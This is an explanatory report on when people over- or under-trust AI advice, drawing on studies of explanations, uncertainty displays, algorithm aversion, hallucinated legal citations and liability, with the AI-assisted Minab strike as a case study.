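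People had opportunities to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because military computer systems didn't share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. In a different but compatible account, CNN's sources said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They did so for the sake of "expediency", the sources said, although the targeting platform contained alerts about it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

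AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg's sources say that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven targeting platform recommended attacking it, among other sites. They also say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the investigation, stresses that Maven informed a human decision and did not order the attack. None of these accounts establishes that Claude, the language model inside Maven, picked the school. Minab is therefore very weak evidence about the reliability of language models, although it is evidence about an AI-assisted process.

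The same error could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US officials blamed partly on out-of-date maps and databases. Maven may have added speed, since Bloomberg reports that it cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. But a school doesn't move, so staff could have checked it before the war began. If the school was among the first day's 1,000 targets and each target took one person an hour to confirm, 125 people could have checked them all in one eight-hour shift, which could have saved 157 lives.

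Even with more time for approval, an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the military's own records would have found that they agreed, because both contained the same mistake. Catching the mistake required separate evidence, such as recent images of the site.

Central Command has since tried to make such checks easier. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which now flags inconsistent intelligence and helps analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more publicly available information about the area around a target. Maven still cannot correct the underlying databases. CNN's sources say officials ignored the earlier alerts. If they are right, new alerts will help only if someone has to resolve them before a strike.

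Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. A military that doesn't investigate what it hit cannot learn how often its targeting system is wrong, even after firing at 13,000 targets.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to improve decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that this is because an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so for many decisions no explanation will help much.

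An explanation can help people catch an AI's wrong answers if the explanation is easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, in which a simulated AI, not a language model, suggested the way out of a maze. Finding the exit of a large maze is slow, but when the AI highlighted its route, people could quickly see whether it crossed a wall. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. This benefit was smaller when the explanation was hard to follow.

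The account also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that links to sources people could open and read helped them avoid wrong answers more than explanations did. Fok and Weld's claim needs qualifying, because an explanation that only persuades people can still raise their scores when the model is usually right.

Most legal and medical judgments are hard to check because they depend on weighing evidence. A doctor who confirms every finding a model cites still has to work out whether those findings outweigh the rest of the evidence, which is most of the original task.

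### Showing people where the model is unsure

If checking everything takes too much effort, a model could mark the parts of its answer that most need checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 Americans who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. They could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

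| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | no clear change | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no clear change | 65% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They clicked links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and ran fewer searches.

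Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the model's uncertainty cues instead of outside evidence. That would be worrying, because the step scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident when wrong.

But the group that checked less did not do noticeably worse. One reason may be that it chose better when to check. People who saw step scores searched the web in 34% of cases when the model was wrong and 16% when it was right, while people who saw no scores did not clearly search more when it was wrong. The checks may also have been poor. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong. For people without medical training, a web search is an imperfect check on a hard medical question, so they lose less by skipping it.

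In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the traffic-light signal that helped doctors did not depend on the advising model's self-assessment, and doctors could respond usefully to a warning.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The finding comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that covered 370 results, mostly on AI systems other than language models. The combination beat the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. Organisations often assume that a person checking an AI will outperform either one alone.

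When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks and worked better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no clear difference, as Fok and Weld's account would lead us to expect if few of them made checking easier.

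As in the earlier example of 100 cases, people can improve on an adviser that is better than they are only if they have a reliable way to tell when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments ended in 2023, but the three trials with doctors compared earlier show the same pattern.

Combining people's answers with a model's can work better than asking people to judge the model. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used a fixed rule to merge doctors' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases, so no doctor had to recognise the models' errors. The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. A hospital could do this for diagnoses, but it would need several independent opinions on each patient, which are expensive.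 The method is harder to apply to a plan of attack, because two plans can't be averaged.

### Making people answer first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. This keeps them from accepting the model's answer by default, and any disagreement shows them where to look more closely. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people and a simulated AI. It also tested two other ways of slowing people down, making them wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. People liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

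However, answering first may simply make people stick to their own view. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI that was not a language model. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, although disagreement was meant to prompt that extra check. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also scored slightly lower when they answered first. When a model is usually right, making people more independent of it can make them less accurate.

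Answering before seeing the model's answer also takes time. The person has to do the whole task first, so checking takes at least as long as the task itself, and the model can't save any work. That can be worthwhile for a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis, but it is much less attractive to a headquarters that adopted the model to process 1,000 targets in a day. It also wouldn't have caught the error at Minab if the officers had formed their own view from the same outdated records.

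## How do errors and misjudged confidence change trust?

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. But people who read a language model's answers tend to overestimate its accuracy. Both findings can be true because readers don't react to mistakes they don't notice.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play admissions officers at a business school. Participants read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted where each had ranked among their classmates. They then chose whether to bet on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model (not a language model). They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the actual rank.

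Before choosing, some participants went through 15 practice applicants and learned the true results. They saw how well the model had done, how well they had done themselves, or both. A control group saw neither.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although its forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five of the paper's experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and 90–97% larger in two experiments on ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Participants who saw both sets of predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

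In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves. However, betting on themselves instead of the model would have cost people only $0.40 on average, since they would have earned $1.38 rather than $1.78.

Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some similar studies, so they repeated the first airline experiment with 1,036 people and found the same effect. They also found it when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's. Attachment to one's own answer therefore can't fully explain the effect, though people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own.

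*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) pointed out that such aversion is hard to reconcile with how widely people rely on algorithms. This may be partly because people start out favouring them. Participants who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in the human, but this preference disappeared once they had watched it make mistakes.

Participants' expectations had also been far too high. In the repeated airline experiment, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. Losing some confidence in the model was therefore sensible, but switching to an even less accurate human forecaster was a mistake.

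The same researchers later found a way to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal publication 2018) reported three experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its predictions, even slightly. Such changes can make a forecast worse, but a good forecast made slightly worse may still be more accurate than the person's own. People can always edit a language model's draft, which may help explain why professionals keep using models that they know make mistakes.

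### When is a strong reaction to one error reasonable?

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about a model and considers every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the model then gets s of n cases right, she should estimate its chance of getting the next one right as (s + 1) / (n + 2). After 49 right answers in a row, her estimate should be 50/51, or 98.0%. If the next answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to 50/52, or 96.2%.

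One mistake can justify a large change in how someone uses a model, even if it lowers their estimate of the model's accuracy by less than two points. When the estimated chance of an error rises from 2.0% to 3.8%, the expected loss from acting on an unchecked answer almost doubles. If an error costs $1,000,000, the expected loss rises from about $20,000 to $38,000, so a perfect check that costs $30,000 becomes worth buying.

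It is a much weaker reason to stop using the model. If the doctor alone would be right 90% of the time, she should still prefer the model's answer when she can use only one. The participants who watched the model beat them and then bet on themselves ignored this comparison.

The existing record also affects how far the estimate should fall. If a hospital has seen the model get 9,800 of 10,000 cases right, another error lowers the estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A doctor who knows that record has little reason to react to one bad answer, unless she learns something new from it.

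Some errors justify less trust because they reveal a whole class of cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose the wrong answer was a drug dose for the only one of the 50 patients who had kidney disease, and the doctor discovers that the model never adjusts doses for such patients. On a ward where one patient in five has kidney disease, the model would be right about 78% of the time (98.0% of the other 80%), far below the simple formula's 96%. She should stop trusting it for patients with kidney disease and trust it as much as before for the rest. Finding the pattern can make the model more useful, because she now knows when to overrule it.

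People also have reason to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a colleague's, because its flaws are shared wherever it is used. A doctor who forgets about kidney disease endangers her own patients, while a model with the same flaw could give wrong doses in every hospital that uses it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which was fair because that model was a fixed formula.

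### Serious errors and late errors

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) measured how a single mistake affects trust. In the study, 364 people worked with a simulated image classifier, not a language model. It checked 14 images for either military security risks or content harmful to children on social media. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it came, then asked people to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

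Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest when a serious mistake came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did.

Reacting to severity makes sense, because the harm an error does matters as much as how often errors happen. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Reacting to timing is harder to justify, because the formula above gives the same estimate for 13 right answers and one wrong answer in any order: 14/16, or 87.5%. A recent error deserves extra weight if the system may have changed, for instance after a software update, but these participants had no reason to think it had.

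Freel and colleagues found that a serious late error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and by 0.55 points on social media, compared with no mistake. Only the military drop was statistically significant, and they conclude that people forgive such errors less readily in that setting. But this doesn't establish that the settings differ, because each combination of conditions had only about 23 people and setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis.

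### Why a language model's errors are hard to anticipate

The image classifier's mistakes were easy to see, but a language model's often aren't, because a false sentence can read as fluently as a true one. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as fact. A person who doesn't know a drug's dose may hesitate or look it up, but a model can invent one and state it as confidently as a correct one. In the study of patients' questions described earlier, people trusted GPT-3's less accurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers.

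A language model's success on one task is also a poor guide to how it will do on the next. People's related skills usually go together, so a colleague who explains a court ruling well can probably also find it in the library. Language models' abilities are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's AI agents, which are built on language models, do research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished tasks without human help.

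| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

A researcher who had watched agents monitor training runs and expected them to write code just as well would overestimate them by 54 percentage points. The agents finished writing code alone only 25% of the time, but an agent that needed one correction from a person would count as a failure, so some of the remaining code may still have been useful.

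The figures also show how quickly experience goes out of date. Someone who gave up on the agents in March, after watching them fail three quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks, would have been right at the time but too pessimistic by October.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A model computes a probability for each possible answer, and this internal confidence often gives some indication of whether the answer is right. People who read only the text don't see it. Steyvers and colleagues used two gaps to measure how much of this information readers miss. To illustrate them, suppose a model answers ten questions and a reader estimates how likely each answer is to be right.

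| | Answers that are right | Model's confidence in each | Reader's confidence in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five answers | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Other five answers | 2 | 40% | 80% |

The model's confidence matches its accuracy in both rows, so its calibration error is zero. The reader expects 80% of the answers to be right, but only 60% are, so the reader's error is 20 points. The difference between the two errors is the calibration gap.

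The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, the model scores 71%. The reader scores 50%, the same as guessing, because they gave every answer the same confidence, so the gap is 21 points.

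In the experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all far weaker than current models. Each answer came with the model's explanation, and participants estimated the chance that it was right. They scored 59–60% on how well their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, compared with 75–78% for the models' internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the chance that an answer was right.

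Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. A participant whose opinion of ChatGPT was accurate for everyday questions would have overestimated it on these. The choice of questions can't easily explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

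Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Both gave the same answer, so the extra words added no accuracy. Across the three models, people's discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with a statement of confidence but no reasons, a difference too small to matter.

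People accepted the model's answer on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Their doubts had some basis, since the model averaged about 50% overall. But distrust improves a decision only if the person has a better alternative, and these people seldom knew a better answer.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models express different levels of certainty. Both gaps narrowed when they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low score. Participants' own answers didn't become more accurate, much as the uncertainty displays described earlier didn't help people with medical questions.

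A model could instead decline to answer when its confidence is low, but confidence is too weak a signal to do this without also withholding many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements in which models' discrimination scores on factual questions are mostly 70–85%, though some of these come from older models such as GPT-4. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by discarding over half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and decline the other 61.

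According to the same paper, most leading models rarely decline to answer, so they answer more questions and hallucinate more often. That may suit someone planning a holiday, but a doctor or commander might prefer 39 answers that are nearly all correct to 100 answers of which 25 are wrong, especially if a human expert can take the questions the model declines.

### Invented court citations

Law has the best public record of what happens when professionals trust a model's false statements. A citation to an American court case follows a strict format, with the parties' names, a volume and page number, the court and the year. A language model can generate a citation in this format whether or not the case exists. If a lawyer asks for a precedent and there isn't one, the model may generate a fictitious one that supports the argument exactly. The false citation reaches the court if the lawyer doesn't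 look it up.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" the judge wrote, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he later called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

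The fullest record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

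These counts don't show how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. They also miss invented citations that lawyers caught before filing or courts never noticed. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

Penalties vary widely. People representing themselves often get only a warning, while many fines for lawyers in the spring of 2026 were between $1,000 and $2,500. But a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Massachusetts, a judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports.

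Fines of that size are large compared with the cost of looking up a case, so lawyers who file unchecked citations are clearly trusting a model too much. Charlotin's database also links some invented cases to specialist products from established legal publishers, which a lawyer might reasonably expect to be safer than a general chatbot.

Officials who examine other people's arguments have made the same mistake. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having relied on invented citations. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that didn't exist.

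### Did lawyers and judges change their behaviour?

The publicity did not put lawyers off AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants reacted very differently, possibly because they watched the errors happen, whereas most lawyers only read about other people's errors. Lawyers can also edit what a model writes, and doing the work without one takes hours.

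Courts have responded with rules as well as fines. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). It is unknown whether such rules make lawyers check more often.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Government had counted only 712 by late December. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and some of the recent decline may disappear as he finds more.

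Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but more careful checking by lawyers would have the same effect. Suppose lawyers draft 10,000 filings with AI, 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and lawyers fail to check one in ten of those. Fifty false filings reach the courts. Halving the model's error rate would cut that to 25, and so would halving the share that lawyers don't check. The database records only the false filings that get through, so its counts can't show how much each change contributed to the decline.

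Other errors are replacing the invented cases. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Free software can check whether a citation matches a real case, but it would not catch these errors. Catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, so a lawyer who checks only that every citation exists could trust the rest of the brief too much.

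## What besides accuracy makes people prefer a human decision?

Even if a model were accurate, transparent and easy to check, some people would still want a human to decide. Many object to machines making moral decisions, or want someone who can make an exception and answer for a mistake. Others may accept a model's answers but distrust the company behind it. Several of these objections apply less when a model only gives advice that a person is free to reject.

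### Machines and moral decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this objection, none of which used a language model. Participants read about a serious decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a computer to make it.

| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
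| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and missile cases, the human and the computer made the same choice with the same result, so a worse outcome can't explain the computer's lower ratings. But participants may have expected the computer to do worse in other cases.

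Bigman and Gray told some people how often a doctor and a computer each succeeded. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% preferred the doctor even though 20 more operations in every 100 would go wrong. The higher success rate mattered only when people could compare the two. Among people who rated just one of them, a rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference.

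Bigman and Gray think people prefer a human to make moral decisions because they believe these decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. On 5-point scales, participants rated the surgical computer 2.3 for thinking and 1.1 for feeling, and the doctor about 4 for each. These ratings statistically accounted for most of the gap in acceptability between the two. However, people may rate a machine's mind lower because they already disapprove of it deciding. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people thought it somewhat more capable of feeling but found its decisions no more acceptable. The researchers suggest that a machine that seems to feel may also unsettle people.

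People still see little feeling in AI, even though many now use language models. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on generative AI, 66% of 199 Americans gave the systems they used the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure. But how much of a mind people saw in these systems was at most weakly related to how much they blamed an AI for an accident. The study was about blame, so it doesn't show whether people would let a language model make a moral decision.

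Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people to choose between the doctor, the computer, and the doctor advised by the computer. 4 chose the computer alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice. The moral objection therefore does little to explain why people reject a language model's advice when a human makes the decision. The objection is stronger when the human's approval is a formality.

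### Wanting someone who can make an exception

Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) tested whether people still prefer a human when an algorithm has no hidden workings. In their experiment, pairs of students earned money by moving sliders. A computer then doubled one student's earnings at random, which left room for disagreement about a fair split. Other participants had already proposed rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares, and the computer drew one. The paired students didn't know which rule it had drawn, but they could pay 10 cents to choose who applied it.

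| Choice offered | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human free to change the rule, or an algorithm that applies it | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| A human who loses their pay for changing the rule, or the same algorithm | 14% | 19% | 67% |

The algorithm only applied a rule that a person had proposed, so people had no reason to fear a hidden bias. They still preferred a human who was free to change the rule. When changing it was costly for the human, most people had no preference. Each version had only about 60 workers, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the versions is large.

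The researchers conclude that people value a human's discretion rather than a human's mere presence. They also argue that the workers were not looking for someone to blame, because workers who were would have wanted the human in both versions. That argument is weaker, because it makes little sense to blame someone for following a rule when they would lose their pay for breaking it.

The workers may have hoped for mercy or attention to their circumstances, much as patients hope a doctor won't treat them as an average case, but they seldom got it. Only 4 of the 20 humans who were free to change the rule did so, and each went back to the rule they had originally proposed. These four seem to have used their discretion to impose their own idea of fairness.

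People don't always prefer a human for such decisions. In another laboratory experiment on dividing money, over 60% of participants preferred the algorithm (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022, *Ruled by robots*). Concern about bias did not drive this preference, so fear of human favouritism doesn't explain why the two results differ. Neither experiment tested a language model, which can respond to details that no rule mentions but can also be biased.

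### Who takes the blame?

A model can't pay damages, lose a licence or go to prison, so after a harmful mistake people look for someone who can. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car protects the passengers by crumpling.

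Very short decision times could leave soldiers with formal control of a weapon, and open to blame, but unable to catch most of its errors. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. It warns that with less time, the operator can end up approving the weapon's choices without judging them. But even five seconds, though enough to press a button, is too short to check a target against other evidence.

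Nguyen and colleagues measured where blame goes when people can't assign it to the AI. Mock jurors divided the fault for accidents such as the loss of a company's data between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the participants, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant's answers changed like this:

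| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI as an option | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Without it | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The company's share of the fault fell even though it had deployed the AI. If a court reduced compensation for a $100,000 injury by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this is expected, because dividing the AI's share among the others in proportion to their existing shares increases all of them. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share. Some of these changes may be noise from asking people the same question twice.

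The public doesn't always blame the nearest human, though. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, which varied how autonomous a military drone was. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the operator less if the drone was more autonomous. This response is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that operators take the blame however little control they have. But a soldier who approves a machine's recommendations in seconds may seem to the public to be in full control. The experiments also measured public opinion, and a military inquiry might judge the operator differently.

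The same experiments give some of the best evidence that trust depends on more than accuracy. Giving the machine more autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought it was, but it reduced their interpersonal trust in it, the kind people have in one another.

Following an AI's advice may protect a decision-maker from blame slightly less than following a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people shifted less responsibility to the adviser when it was an AI, but the gap was only about two points on a measure that averaged around 36. They did not punish the decision-maker more for following an AI's advice than for following a person's.

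When an algorithm makes a bad decision, sometimes nobody takes the blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person, because they saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's discrimination. Someone who fears unfair treatment therefore has a practical reason to want a human decision, since others are more likely to hold the company liable if it discriminates.

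### Doctors who consult or overrule AI

Doctors generally expect to take the blame for decisions they make with AI. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said that, as the prescriber, "it's still 100% on me". Another worried that a record of whether they had followed the AI's recommendation could be used against them. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German trainee doctors who used language models said that responsibility for the decision stayed with the physician.

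Radiologists' legal risk depends on what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The AI in the case looked for abnormalities in scans and was not a language model.

| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
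|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Jurors were harshest on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI. In a later experiment with 282 people by some of the same researchers, how the radiologist reached that decision also mattered. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53% did.

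Support from an AI can make the same treatment look more reasonable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told American adults about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had consulted an AI, again not a language model, and had given either the standard dose or a different one. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 to 7.

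| | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support for the doctor's dose added 0.42 points, whether or not the dose was standard, while keeping to the standard dose added 0.29. German courts rely on physicians as experts, and German physicians also thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice when that advice matched standard care.

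Once an AI has given an opinion, fear of a lawsuit mostly encourages doctors to follow it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and extra tests as a result. Doctors also get little legal credit for correctly overruling an AI. All these experiments began with an injured patient, as real malpractice cases do, and a patient whose doctor rightly ignored a false alarm has no reason to sue.

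Colleagues, by contrast, give doctors a reason to avoid AI altogether. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai et al., 2025) asked 276 clinicians to judge a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 if the doctor used no generative AI, 4.99 if the doctor used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 if the doctor used it as the main decision-making tool. Yet the same clinicians considered generative AI somewhat useful for making accurate assessments. They answered in August 2024, and attitudes may have softened since.

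The reactions of jurors and colleagues can make it safest for a doctor not to consult an AI. 56% of jurors side against a radiologist who misses a bleed without using AI, while nearly 75% side against one who overruled a correct AI. Doctors who don't consult an AI also avoid looking less skilled to their colleagues.

That choice can be sensible for the doctor and bad for her patients. Suppose a model's advice would prevent two serious errors a year. Each error costs a patient $100,000 but costs the doctor only $5,000, because few patients sue and insurance covers most claims. Using the model would save patients $200,000 and the doctor $10,000. But if colleagues think less of her for using it and send her fewer patients, and this costs her $20,000, she is $10,000 better off without it. She could therefore decide not to use the model even if she believes its advice is excellent.

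Avoiding AI may not protect doctors from liability for long, because their patients use it. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that American malpractice law may require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot. A doctor who had never used a chatbot could then be liable for failing to ask. Etkin and Joralemon cite a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, which are dangerous together.

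### Distrust of the supplier

People can also trust an AI's answers more than they trust the company that sells it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that surveys in Europe and America had found that the public was wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. Such surveys are weak evidence about whether people trust an AI's advice. Someone may distrust technology executives because of their wealth or political influence and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a drug. People similarly take medicines from companies they dislike.

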